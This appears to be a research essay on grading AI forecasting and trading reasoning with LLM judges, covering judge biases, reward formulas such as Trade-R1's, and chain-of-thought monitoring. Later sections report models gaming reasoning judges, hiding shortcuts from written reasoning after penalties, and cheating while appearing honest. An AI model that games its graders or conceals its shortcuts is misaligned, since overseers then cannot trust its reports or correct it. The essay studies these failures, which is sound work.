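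When a forecaster has a track record, it predicts their overall accuracy better than the composite does. In a test across seasons, accuracy in the previous year correlated .70 with accuracy in the current one, compared with .55 for the composite. For single forecasts, the composite did slightly better, at .16 compared with .13. It also needs only one rationale, so a grader can use it on a forecaster with no track record.

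GPT-4o might have remembered how events from 2011 to 2015 turned out, so Karvetski and colleagues applied the same weights to a second dataset. Its questions resolved in summer 2025, long after the model's knowledge cut-off, so memory can't explain the results. The correlations were .16 for 42,809 single forecasts and .46 for 2,221 forecasters, though all the forecasts concerned only 24 questions.

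### Human ratings and the pull of length

In the tournament's last season, other forecasters rated some of the rationales for usefulness on a five-point scale, using a checklist from their training. Across 5,190 rationales with at least three ratings each, the average rating correlated only .07 with the accuracy of single forecasts, while the composite correlated .23. For the 141 forecasters with enough ratings, the correlations were .40 and .50, a difference that was not statistically significant.

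The raters liked long rationales. Their ratings correlated .62 with the square root of the word count, which was almost unrelated to accuracy (−.03). They also gave almost no weight to extreme confidence, the strongest sign of a poor forecast in the same data. They often disagreed with each other, with an average kappa of .24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the raters. The composite's weights came from earlier seasons' accuracy data, but nobody adjusted the ratings to predict accuracy. The raters also saw the rationale without the probability, so they couldn't notice when the two didn't match.

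In the second dataset, readers rated how helpful they found each rationale. For single forecasts, these ratings correlated with accuracy about as strongly as the composite did (.19 versus .16). The difference was statistically significant, but with only 24 questions I wouldn't rely on it as evidence that the ratings predict accuracy better. For forecasters, the composite correlated more strongly with accuracy than the ratings did (.46 versus .33). The ratings still correlated strongly with length (.53).

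People's ratings of reasoning can predict the accuracy of single forecasts about as well as the composite does, but they can also be nearly useless. It isn't clear which of the many differences between the two datasets explains this.

### How noise lowers the correlation

A correlation of .19 sounds weak, but luck would keep it low even for a good grade. Suppose that the quality of the reasoning accounts for a share v of the variance in scores, and that the rest is luck unrelated to the grade. Then

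measured correlation = (correlation between grade and true quality) × √v.

If a grade correlates 0.6 with true quality, and quality accounts for 10% of the variance in single-question scores, the measured correlation between grades and scores is 0.6 × √0.1 = 0.19. The 0.6 and the 10% are illustrative, since nobody observes true quality.

In the launch example, even a perfect reasoning grade would correlate only weakly with accuracy. Suppose half of all forecasts are Model A's 0.7, half are Model B's 0.9, and the grade always distinguishes them. Across many launches, each with a 0.7 chance of success, the grade would correlate only about 0.07 with the Brier score. Scoring each forecast relative to a crowd forecast of 0.8 removes much of the shared luck but raises the correlation only to about 0.21.

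Averaging over n independent questions raises quality's share of the variance to

nv / (1 + (n − 1)v).

If v is 10% for one question, it is 74% for the average of 25. The grade that had a correlation of 0.19 would then have one of 0.51. Luck can't fully explain the gap between 0.19 and 0.51, even though this calculation matches the results for forecasters.

If that were the only cause, every measure would have risen by the same factor, about 2.7. But the older text analysis rose by a factor of more than six, and length rose from below .01 to .24, so other things changed too. The seasonal measure rewards people for updating their forecasts, while the single-forecast measure uses only the first one. Averaging many rationales also reduces errors in the grades, and the researchers fitted separate weights for the two levels. People who write careful rationales may also spend more time on every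 question.

Noisier outcomes increase the number of forecasts needed to test whether reasoning grades predict accuracy. Detecting a true correlation of .19 with 80% power at the 5% level takes about 215 independent forecasts, while detecting a correlation of .07 takes about 1,600.

### Bad logic behind a right answer

Even a good rubric produces bad grades if the judge applies it badly. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) introduced a set of bias tests for LLM judges, including one for whether they overlook fallacies.

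*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* reran these tests in October 2026. Its fallacy test uses 500 maths and science questions, each with two correct answers. A language model rewrites the better answer so that its reasoning no longer makes sense, for example by arguing that 3.8 is greater than 3.11 because it has fewer digits. The judge should now prefer the other answer.

Eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of text, mostly noticed the bad logic. The probability they gave to the broken answer fell by a median of 0.83. So judges can notice bad logic, at least when the mistake is blatant and they can compare the answer with a sound one, which a judge grading a single trace can't do.

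Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, found more trouble when models judged single rationales. They asked ten models to write answers with deliberately flawed reasoning and then assess what they had written. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the assessments agreed with the instructions at 0.79 when the answer was wrong and 0.58 when it was right. Results for right answers ranged from 1.00 for GPT-4o to −0.05 for GPT-5. Some of the gap between right and wrong answers may come from the writing stage, since it is probably harder to write bad reasoning that ends in the right answer.

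Judges can also fill gaps in an argument without noticing. In an example from *LogicGraph* (2026), a proof omits a rule that one of its steps needs. A formal checker rejected the step, but the LLM judges accepted it. Forecasts have many such gaps. Model B's trace goes from an enthusiastic press release to a likely successful launch, and a judge might supply the missing premise that such press releases predict success.

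A fluent explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 judges assessed candidate answers with and without explanations. A plausible explanation reduced the share of wrong answers they rejected by about 13 percentage points. Judges accepted answers they had called definitely incorrect 36% to 39% of the time when the answer came with a plausible explanation, and 10% of the time when the explanation offered no support. Two of the newer judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, became stricter instead.

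### Earlier scores and source labels

Judges also react to information unrelated to the reasoning. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one version, the prompt described the text as a revision, gave an attempt number, and included a previous score that was actually a random number below 4.

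Seven of the eight judges gave lower grades in that version. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama 3.3 70B's fell by only 0.03. The design can't separate the effect of the score from that of the attempt number.

A second experiment used messages that people had sorted into three categories. GPT-4.1 reviewed 222 messages that an earlier classifier had labelled wrongly. It classified 21.6% of them correctly when it didn't see the wrong label and 11.3% when it did. In a separate set, it classified 167 messages correctly without seeing a label, then switched to the wrong answer on 17 of them after seeing the label.

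Source labels can have even larger effects. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six judges to choose between pairs of answers with invented labels, then swapped the labels and measured how much the choices changed. Swapping the labels 2025 and 1950 on pairs of factual explanations changed GPT-4o's rate of choosing the first answer by 30 percentage points. For short stories, the same swap changed Claude 3 Haiku's rate by 71 points. Labels for gender and ethnicity had little effect.

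The judges' explanations rarely disclosed these influences. GPT-4o never mentioned the dates. On factual questions, Gemma 3 mentioned them 46% of the time and Qwen3 57% of the time, but their choices still changed by 37 and 32 points. *The Silent Judge*, an earlier study of two judges, found no explanation that mentioned a source or date label. Reading a judge's explanation is therefore a poor way to find out what influenced its grade.

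Newer LLM judges have improved in some respects. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found that, beyond the changes expected by chance, swapping the order of two answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts from 2026 judges, compared with 21 and 37 in 100 for two judges from 2024. The 2026 judges also penalised padding, unlike the human raters who rewarded length, but they were still sensitive to emotional tone and invented citations.

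### Which remedies work

The most reliable remedy is to withhold anything the judge doesn't need, such as earlier scores, model names and the outcome. If the judge compares two traces, the grader can present them in both orders and average the answers.

Instructions to the grader are less dependable. On one summarising task, Kapetanovic and colleagues found that showing GPT-4.1 an earlier score lowered its grade by 0.43 points. The drop grew to 0.63 when they asked it to analyse each criterion step by step, and was still 0.46 when they told it to ignore the earlier score. On the messages, however, the same kind of warning eliminated a 7.8-point loss in accuracy.

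Warning a judge about gaps in its reference material can also replace one mistake with another. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), judges given an incomplete record to check documents against missed faults they had caught from the text alone. After a warning about the gaps, Gemini and GPT-5.5 caught most or all of these faults again, but their false alarms also returned. They seem to have switched from trusting the record to trusting the text, without weighing the two case by case. This matters for forecasting rubrics that give the judge reference material, since that material may be incomplete.

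### Testing a judge that knows the outcome

The published tests that come closest to measuring outcome bias in LLM judges mostly measure hindsight bias instead. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a test in which a model estimates a quantity with and without seeing the true value. A shift towards the true value counts as hindsight bias. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* compares the probabilities models give before an outcome with their attempts to reconstruct those probabilities afterwards, with and without an instruction to ignore what happened.

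A judge could pass both tests and still mark down a trace because the rocket failed. It might correctly identify 0.7 as a reasonable probability in December but grade the research behind it much more strictly.

Experiments on people suggest a more direct test. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) explains that participants in such studies typically rate a decision, learn the outcome and then rate the same decision again. For an LLM judge, the procedure could be:

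1. Collect traces on questions whose outcomes the judge can't know from its training data.
2. Grade each trace in three separate sessions. In one, say nothing about the outcome. In another, say that the event happened, and in the third, that it didn't.
3. For each trace, subtract the grade after a bad result for the forecast from the grade after a good one, then average the differences.

The sessions have to be separate because the judge might otherwise anchor on its own first grade. Including a session with no outcome shows whether a good outcome raises the grade or a bad one lowers it. If the difference in grades has a standard deviation of one point across traces, about 87 traces are enough to detect an average bias of 0.3 points.

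### Checking a judge against expert grades

A small set of expert grades can reveal many of a judge's faults before anyone relies on the judge. Suppose experts and a judge each grade the same 100 traces as pass or fail, without seeing the outcomes or each other's grades.

| | Experts pass | Experts fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 70 | 12 |
| Judge fails | 8 | 10 |

They agree on 80 traces, which sounds good. But the experts passed 78% of traces and the judge 82%, so two graders who passed traces at random at those rates would agree 68% of the time. Kappa compares the actual agreement with this figure:

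κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.38.

The judge also passed 12 of the 22 traces that the experts failed, or 55%. With so few bad traces, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 35% to 73%, so it helps to include extra bad traces, such as ones with planted errors. It also helps to have two experts grade each trace, because a judge can't be expected to agree with experts more than the experts agree with each other.

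A statistical model can check whether the judge favours certain traces. UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, proposes including the type of grader as one of the factors that predict a grade. For Models A and B, a simple version would be

grade = baseline + a × (grader is an LLM) + b × (trace is from B) + c × (both).

a measures how much higher the judge grades than the experts in general, and c measures how much extra it adds to B's grades. If c is large, the judge may rank the two models incorrectly even if its grades are right on average. The same method can test whether the judge gives extra credit to long traces, or to traces whose forecasts turned out right.

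Splitting a rubric into parts doesn't always make a judge more accurate. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five judge designs on essays, biology tasks and attempts to get models to produce harmful material. A single rubric in one prompt came closest to the expert grades, with errors 9 to 25 percentage points smaller than the baseline judges'. Breaking the rubric into separate criteria did worse.

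By contrast, *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) used one judge for the final answer and four for different kinds of faulty steps. Together, the five judges agreed closely with human labels, scoring 0.93 out of 1 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed errors and false alarms. Steps in a proof may be easier to check separately than the qualities of an essay. Forecasts contain both, so a developer should probably test both designs.

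Agreement with experts doesn't establish that the grades predict accuracy. If a judge perfectly copied the tournament's human raters, its grades would have a correlation of only .07 with the accuracy of single forecasts. A process grade for forecasts needs to be checked against both expert ratings and accuracy.

### Do the same patterns work for model traces?

The sixty patterns come from people who usually wrote a few dozen words and didn't have to write anything. Someone who mentioned past cases had probably looked at them. Only 19% of the rationales used statistical reasoning, so it could distinguish some forecasters from others. A model can easily write a paragraph about base rates for every question, and if every trace contains one, graders can't use it to tell which traces are better.

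The composite was also most useful among the lowest-scoring rationales, which relied on gut feeling or vague generalities. Traces from current models rarely look like that, so they may all fall in the range where the composite added little, although this needs testing.

Models can write answers that are good in form but poor in substance. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), models took a Polish legal exam that included writing a judgment. GPT-4.1 did best, with 37 points out of 100, and human examiners said its text "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". An automatic examiner gave too much credit for style and length, and sometimes came close to passing answers with fatal errors.

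*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) raises a further doubt. If a judge can't tell whether an answer is right, it may not be able to tell whether the reasoning is right either. That would be a serious problem for forecasts, where nobody knows the answer yet. But a judge with access to the sources can still check, without knowing the answer, whether Model A quoted the launch record correctly and whether its forecast of 0.7 follows from its own estimates. I expect checks like these to carry over to models better than patterns of wording do, because wording is easier to imitate.

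The results so far on model traces are mixed. Chai and colleagues found no clear link between errors and accuracy in their audit, but training on their rubric improved forecasts. Neither result shows whether the patterns that Karvetski and colleagues found in people's rationales predict accuracy for models.

An experiment could distinguish imitation from better reasoning. Karvetski and colleagues found that people randomly assigned to probability training scored higher on statistical reasoning and use of facts. A developer could tell a model to use base rates on a random half of several hundred questions, then compare the two halves' pattern scores and Brier scores. If only the pattern scores improved, the instruction probably made the model sound like a better forecaster without making its forecasts more accurate.

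## Combining reasoning grades with outcomes in one reward

A developer who doesn't fully trust either reasoning grades or outcomes can train a model on both. The outcome should lower the reward for traces that sound good but lead to bad decisions, and the grade should lower the reward for lucky guesses. Whether this works depends on the formula that combines them and on how the model raises its grade.

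The main published example, *Trade-R1* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026), used several such reward formulas to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to pick shares, and compared the results.

### Three checks on a share purchase

Every trading day, the model receives about 30,000 tokens of financial news and market data. It also receives one of 15 investment styles, such as looking for reliable dividends or for struggling companies with new managers. It writes out its reasoning and picks a few shares. The outcome, r, is the return on those shares over the next ten trading days, minus trading costs and the return on the CSI 300 index.

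Sun and colleagues argue that training on r alone produces "momentum machines", models that buy past winners and make up reasons for it. They therefore grade the reasoning too:

1. Software finds the passages in the news that name the chosen shares and keeps those closest in meaning to the model's output. This cuts the judge's reading to about 10,000 tokens.
2. An LLM judge, Doubao-seed-1.8, gives three scores between 0 and 1. Factuality is how well the evidence supports the reasoning, deduction is how well the decision follows from the reasoning, and consistency is how well the decision fits the evidence.
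3. The reasoning grade s is the average of the three.

Suppose a trace quotes an earnings report correctly (0.9) and buys the share because of it (0.9), but ignores a lawsuit mentioned in the same passages (0.6). Then s is 0.8.

Averaging the grades can hide a serious fault. A trace that invents its facts might get 0 for factuality but 1 for the other two criteria, for an average of 0.67, whereas SEIPH's hard gate would give it −1. The judge is also given only passages that name the chosen shares, so it may miss a warning about the whole industry.

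Sun and colleagues print one complete trace, for the US market on 13 August 2025. The model had to find distressed companies with new management. It wrote repeatedly that the news mentioned no new managers and no debt reduction, but it bought five companies, mostly because their earnings had beaten analysts' estimates. Its reason for choosing CoreWeave was that strong sales guidance might indicate restructuring. Most of the trace's figures are correct, and good earnings are a reason to buy, so the trace could score well on factuality and consistency. It should lose marks for deduction, but Sun and colleagues don't report its grade.

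### Four rewards for the same trade

The table shows the reward for a trace with a reasoning grade of 0.9 or 0.3 after a 5% gain or a 5% loss. Returns are in percentage points. Sun and colleagues don't state their unit, but they chose the 2 in the additive rule to balance its two parts, which makes sense only if returns are in percentage points. If r were 0.05 instead of 5, the additive reward would depend almost entirely on the judge's grade.

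| Rule | Gain, s = 0.9 | Gain, s = 0.3 | Loss, s = 0.9 | Loss, s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only: r | 5 | 5 | −5 | −5 |
| Additive: r + 2s | 6.8 | 5.6 | −3.2 | −4.4 |
| Simple product: r × s | 4.5 | 1.5 | −4.5 | −1.5 |
| Asymmetric: r(0.5 + s) for gains, r(2 − s) for losses | 7.0 | 4.0 | −5.5 | −8.5 |

The simple product goes wrong in the last two columns. After a loss, it penalises the badly reasoned trace by only 1.5 but the well reasoned one by 4.5, so training favours the bad reasoning. The asymmetric rule reverses this by penalising a loss more when the reasoning is poor.

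None of these rules ranks an unlucky sound trace above a lucky poor one when the returns are this large. Under the asymmetric rule, the lucky poor trace gets 4.0 and the unlucky sound one gets −5.5, a gap of 9.5 compared with 10 for outcomes alone. The additive rule can rank the sound trace higher when returns are small. If the poor trace gains 0.5% and the sound one loses 0.5%, the poor trace gets 1.1 and the sound one gets 1.3.

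### Does the model know when it will lose?

A model writes its reasoning before it knows the return, so it can't simply reason badly on the days when it loses. But it may be able to tell that some of its picks are weak. If a trade has a chance g of gaining 5% and otherwise loses 5%, the expected rewards are:

- additive: 10g − 5 + 2s
- simple product: (10g − 5) × s
- asymmetric: 12.5g − 10 + 5s

If the reward is simply the reasoning grade multiplied by the outcome score, a better grade raises the expected reward only when the pick has a more than 50% chance of success. At 40%, a better grade makes the expected reward more negative, so the model does best by writing reasoning that the judge will grade poorly.

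The formulas also show that the asymmetric rule is closer to the additive one than it looks. Under both, each point of reasoning grade adds an amount that doesn't depend on the chance of success. This amount is always 2 under the additive rule, but under the asymmetric rule it equals the size of the gain or loss, so the grade counts most when prices move a lot.

For an even bet that gains or loses m points, the expected asymmetric reward is m(s − 0.75), where s is the grade. Once a model's grades are above 0.75, its average reward rises if it chooses more volatile shares, even if they have no expected advantage over the index. The results show only a faint sign of this. On the Chinese market, the worst fall from a peak was 12.0% with the asymmetric reward and 10.9% with outcomes only, but the additive reward, which has no such incentive, also produced 12.0%.

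Sun and colleagues tested the simple product. The model trained on it averaged a reasoning grade of 0.711 on trades that gained and 0.578 on trades that lost. The model trained on the asymmetric reward averaged 0.966 on trades that lost. They conclude that the first model learned from the simple product to lower its grade when it expected a loss.

That may be right, but the same gap could also appear because better reasoning led to better trades, and a grade that tracks sound reasoning would then be higher on winning trades. The missing comparison is the gap in grades between winning and losing trades for the model trained only on outcomes, which could not increase its reward by lowering its grade. If that gap were just as large, the simple product wouldn't be the cause.

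### The same rules with a Brier score

The choice of rule matters even more for forecasts, because the usual reward, the negative Brier score, is never above zero. In the launch example, the rubric gave Model A's trace 0.90 and Model B's 0.43. Multiplying each model's reward by its grade gives:

| | Launch succeeds | Launch fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, answer 0.7 | −0.09 × 0.90 = −0.08 | −0.49 × 0.90 = −0.44 |
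| Model B, answer 0.9 | −0.01 × 0.43 = −0.004 | −0.81 × 0.43 = −0.35 |

B now gets the higher reward whether or not the rocket flies, because its poor grade shrinks its penalty. If the developer uses 1 minus the Brier score instead, A gets the higher reward in both cases, with 0.82 against 0.43 if the rocket flies and 0.46 against 0.08 if it doesn't. This change adds 1 to every outcome reward, which reverses the result here but would make no difference to ordinary outcome training.

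An additive rule avoids this problem. Suppose the reward is the negative Brier score plus w times the grade. After a success, B scores 0.08 higher on the Brier term and A scores 0.47w higher on the grade term. A gets the higher total reward in both cases if w is above about 0.17.

This protection lasts only while the judge can tell the two traces apart. If B learns to add a paragraph about base rates and also gets 0.90, only the Brier score separates them, and B again wins seven times out of ten. The grade can also distort the forecast if it depends partly on the stated probability, because the model then maximizes its reward by moving its forecast towards a number the judge grades as reasonable.

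### Results on two stock markets

Sun and colleagues trained on Chinese data from July 2024 to June 2025 and tested on both markets from July to October 2025. The trained models' results are averages over five random seeds, and the ± values are standard deviations.

| Training reward | Chinese return | Chinese grade | US return | US grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 32.6% ± 2.6 | 0.90 | 16.9% ± 4.0 | 0.77 |
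| Outcome only | 37.6% ± 1.8 | 0.44 | 12.6% ± 1.2 | 0.66 |
| Additive | 39.4% ± 1.2 | 0.96 | 11.4% ± 2.8 | 0.76 |
| Asymmetric | 37.8% ± 1.7 | 0.97 | 15.3% ± 4.3 | 0.78 |

When Sun and colleagues trained on outcomes alone, the reasoning grade fell from 0.90 to 0.44 and the rate of made-up claims rose from 1.9% to 22.5%. Returns also rose, so a developer who looked only at returns would have seen an improvement. With the asymmetric reward, the rate of made-up claims was 0.1%, and returns were about the same as with outcomes alone.

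Sun and colleagues also say that the asymmetric reward generalises better to a new market, but the evidence is weak. Its lead over outcome-only training in the US is 2.7 points, with a standard error of about 2.0. That standard error reflects only differences between training runs. Every run used the same four months of prices, which is too short a period to separate skill from market luck.

The untrained model also earned more in the US than any of the trained ones. So did Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, with returns between 18.4% and 21.3%. Training probably taught the model something about Chinese shares in that period that didn't help in the US and may have hurt its performance there.

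### Does a smaller reward contain less noise?

Sun and colleagues give a mathematical argument for the asymmetric rule. They write the return as

r = r* + ξ,

where r* is the part that the reasoning justifies and ξ is noise. When a trade gains through luck and its reasoning grade is close to 0, the rule multiplies the return by 0.5. This cuts the variance of the reward to a quarter, so they conclude that the rule suppresses noise.

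But the multiplier shrinks r* just as much as it shrinks ξ. If the justified part is 0.5 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 5, halving both gives 0.25 and 2.5, so the ratio is still 0.1. The training algorithm, GRPO, also cancels any uniform shrinking because it divides by the standard deviation of the eight attempts' rewards, which halves when all eight rewards are halved.

The argument also covers only gains. When a trade with a grade of 0 loses money, the multiplier is 2, which makes the variance four times as large. For a trade that gains or loses 5%, the two possible rewards differ by 5 × (0.5 + s) + 5 × (2 − s) = 12.5, whatever the grade s. With outcomes alone, they differ by 10, so the asymmetric reward is 25% noisier than the return for such trades.

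Giving different traces different weights can still help, if the grade tracks sound reasoning. Take two trades, one based on sound reasoning with a true advantage of 1 point and one based on poor reasoning with none, each with noise of 5 points. Adding their returns gives a signal of 1 and noise of 7.1, a ratio of 0.14. If the developer multiplies the sound trade by 1.4 and the poor one by 0.8, the ratio rises to 0.17. If the judge gets the two the wrong way round, it falls to 0.10. (This applies the multipliers for gains throughout. For losses, the asymmetric rule gives more weight to the poor trade.)

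The rule's larger effect is that the model learns much faster from the judge than from the market. Suppose sound reasoning earns an extra 0.5 points per trade, with a standard deviation of 5. Detecting this from returns takes about 1,570 trades of each kind, at the usual 80% power and 5% level. Under the asymmetric rule, a grade of 0.9 instead of 0.3 adds 3 points of reward on a 5% trade, and detecting that difference takes only about 68 trades of each kind. Training will therefore raise the grade long before it improves the model's choice of shares, so the results depend heavily on the judge.

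One of Sun and colleagues' experiments suggests this. When the judge received the full 30,000 tokens instead of the selected passages, the trained model returned 26.5% on the Chinese market, below the untrained model's 32.6%.

### When the training judge marks the exam

Doubao-seed-1.8 is the only judge Sun and colleagues name, and the grade they report is the same s they used in the reward. So the 0.97 shows that training raised this judge's score, but it doesn't establish that another judge, or a person, would find the reasoning better.

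The US results give some reason to doubt that the model learned to reason more carefully in general, since some of the improvement should then have carried over from the Chinese market. The asymmetric reward raised the grade from 0.90 to 0.97 on the Chinese market, but in the US the trained model got 0.777 and the untrained one 0.774. The rate of made-up claims was slightly higher after training, at 8.0% compared with 6.9%. The change of language from Chinese to English may explain part of the failure.

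The grades of other models are also odd. On the Chinese market, Claude 4 Sonnet got 0.54 and DeepSeek-R1 got 0.58, while the untrained 8-billion-parameter model got 0.90. The grade s may mostly measure how closely a trace sticks to the supplied news, which would penalize a model for drawing on wider knowledge. Higher grades also did not consistently go with higher returns, as DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest grade in the US but the highest return.

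Sun and colleagues stopped training at a preset step to reduce computing costs. They acknowledge that with longer training, the model might have learned to get around the checks, which they call "verifier hacking".

### When training changes what a model admits

A model can raise its reasoning grade by reasoning better, or by writing what the judge likes without changing its decisions. The returns Sun and colleagues report fit both possibilities. On the Chinese market, the outcome-only model earned 37.6% with a reasoning grade of 0.44, and the asymmetric model earned 37.8% with a grade of 0.97. The two models may have bought similar shares, with only the asymmetric model learning to cite the news for them, or the asymmetric model may have reasoned more carefully and happened to find equally good shares.

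A developer could tell these apart by removing the passages a trace relies on and asking the model again. If the model still buys the same shares, those passages probably weren't the reason for its decision. Xu and colleagues note that unfaithful reasoning is particularly hard to detect in forecasting, because nobody knows the right answer when the model makes its forecast.

Google has reported a clear case of training pressure changing what a model writes. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut here means getting a good score without doing the task properly. The run was small and wasn't part of any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety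 & Security Report* (2026):

- Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared in the reasoning, fell by 61%.
- Features of the solutions that go with shortcuts became 26% more common.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% reflects a real increase in shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4/11.2 = 4.1). In a comparable run without the penalty, the model discussed shortcuts about as often throughout. The penalty therefore probably caused the model to discuss them less, though this compares only two runs.

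OpenAI researchers had earlier warned of the same effect in *CoT Monitoring*, which describes a coding agent whose written reasoning showed that it was cheating. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a commentary on that paper, quotes its conclusion that monitoring a model's reasoning can catch far more misbehaviour than monitoring its actions alone. But if developers train directly against the misbehaviour they find in the reasoning, models can quickly learn to hide their intentions and keep misbehaving.

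The pressure can come from a judge or from a KL penalty, which many developers add to discourage a model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* found that with this penalty, open models learned to cheat while writing as though they were honestly solving the problem.

Google penalized admissions of bad behaviour, which directly encourages a model to leave them out. Sun and colleagues rewarded agreement with evidence, which may not have the same effect, because a reward for citing evidence encourages the model to find it, and that may improve the decision. But both methods reward what the model writes. If the judge prefers arguments based on the news, a model that buys a share because its price has been rising has no incentive to state that reason.

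### Grading evidence and actions

One response is to reward what a model does instead of what it writes about its thinking. Software can check whether Model A opened the company's launch record, and Model B would get no credit for mentioning past delays if it never searched for them.

These checks are harder to satisfy with good prose, but a model can still pass them without using what it finds. It might open the launch record every time and answer 0.9 whatever the record contains. The Brier score would penalize that on average, which is a good reason to keep the outcome in the reward.

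Even if a developer leaves the written reasoning out of the reward and grades only the final output, the reasoning may still become less informative. *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes experiments in simple artificial tasks where researchers applied the training penalty only to the final output. When they penalized a model for mentioning in its output that it had cheated, the model stopped mentioning it in its reasoning too. They suspect that the same would happen in more realistic settings.

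### Keeping a second judge out of training

A developer who trains on reasoning grades can use a different judge for evaluation, ideally one from another company with a differently worded rubric. If the training judge's average grade rises from 0.90 to 0.97 and the second judge's stays flat, the model has probably learned to fit the first judge's biases. This comparison misses biases that both judges share, and LLM judges have many in common, so experts should also grade a sample of traces from before and after training.

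Accuracy on new questions is another check that the training judge can't influence. Chai and colleagues trained on rubric grades but tested their models with Brier scores, so their gain on ForecastBench can't come only from learning to earn higher grades from the judge. Sun and colleagues' returns provide the same check but are much noisier.

Xiao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *FinanceHarness*, use one rubric judge for both jobs. Their benchmark, FinanceGym, asks agents to write financial research reports using only articles published before a cutoff date. They also trained a 27-billion-parameter model on 172 separate, automatically generated questions. The reward was

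0.6 × rubric score + 0.4 × judge's score for the report and trace,

with the second part covering coherence, support from sources and the quality of the research steps.

Training raised the model's benchmark score from 32.4% to 32.8%, a gain of 0.4 points, which is smaller than the 0.8-point standard error on the first score. Reusing the judge therefore hardly matters here, since there was almost no gain to explain. Because training used only 172 questions, the result is also weak evidence that such rewards don't work. The tools and procedures that Xiao and colleagues built around the same model raised its score much more, from 25.3% to 32.4%, before any training.

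### Using reasoning grades only for measurement

The most cautious option is to train on outcomes alone and use reasoning grades only to monitor the model. The model then has no direct incentive to tailor its reasoning to get good grades, so a bad grade is more likely to indicate a real problem. Google similarly doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

FinanceGym shows what a developer can learn by reporting the two kinds of grade separately. Some of its criteria cover facts an agent could have found before the cutoff, and others cover what happened afterwards.

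| System | Evidence before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.1% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 47.5% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.8% | 12.8% |
| FinanceHarness, untrained | 45.7% | 11.8% |

The two systems that gathered the most evidence anticipated the fewest later events. The differences in the last column are small and may be partly luck, but the combined score alone would have hidden them. FinanceHarness's combined score of 32.4% implies that evidence gets about three fifths of the weight, so a system can score well overall without anticipating many later events.

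The low figures for later events are hard to interpret, because nobody knows how many of those events a good analyst could have foreseen. The separation is also incomplete, because the judge has access to evidence from after the cutoff even when it scores criteria that concern only earlier facts. Outcome bias could therefore affect the evidence grades. Withholding the later evidence for those criteria would be an easy improvement.

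If reasoning grades are used only for measurement, they don't help training separate luck from skill. The traces may also get worse without being penalized, and a gibberish trace is no more useful for monitoring than one written to please a judge. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, training on outcomes alone cut the reasoning grade by half, and Turtel and colleagues had to add penalties for gibberish to keep their model's traces readable.

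Developers can also bring the pressure back without noticing. If a developer trains 20 versions of a model on outcomes and releases the one with the best reasoning grade, the grade has influenced the final model, though much less than it would have as a reward. If the developer also changes the training setup every time the grades look bad, the effect could become much larger over many rounds.
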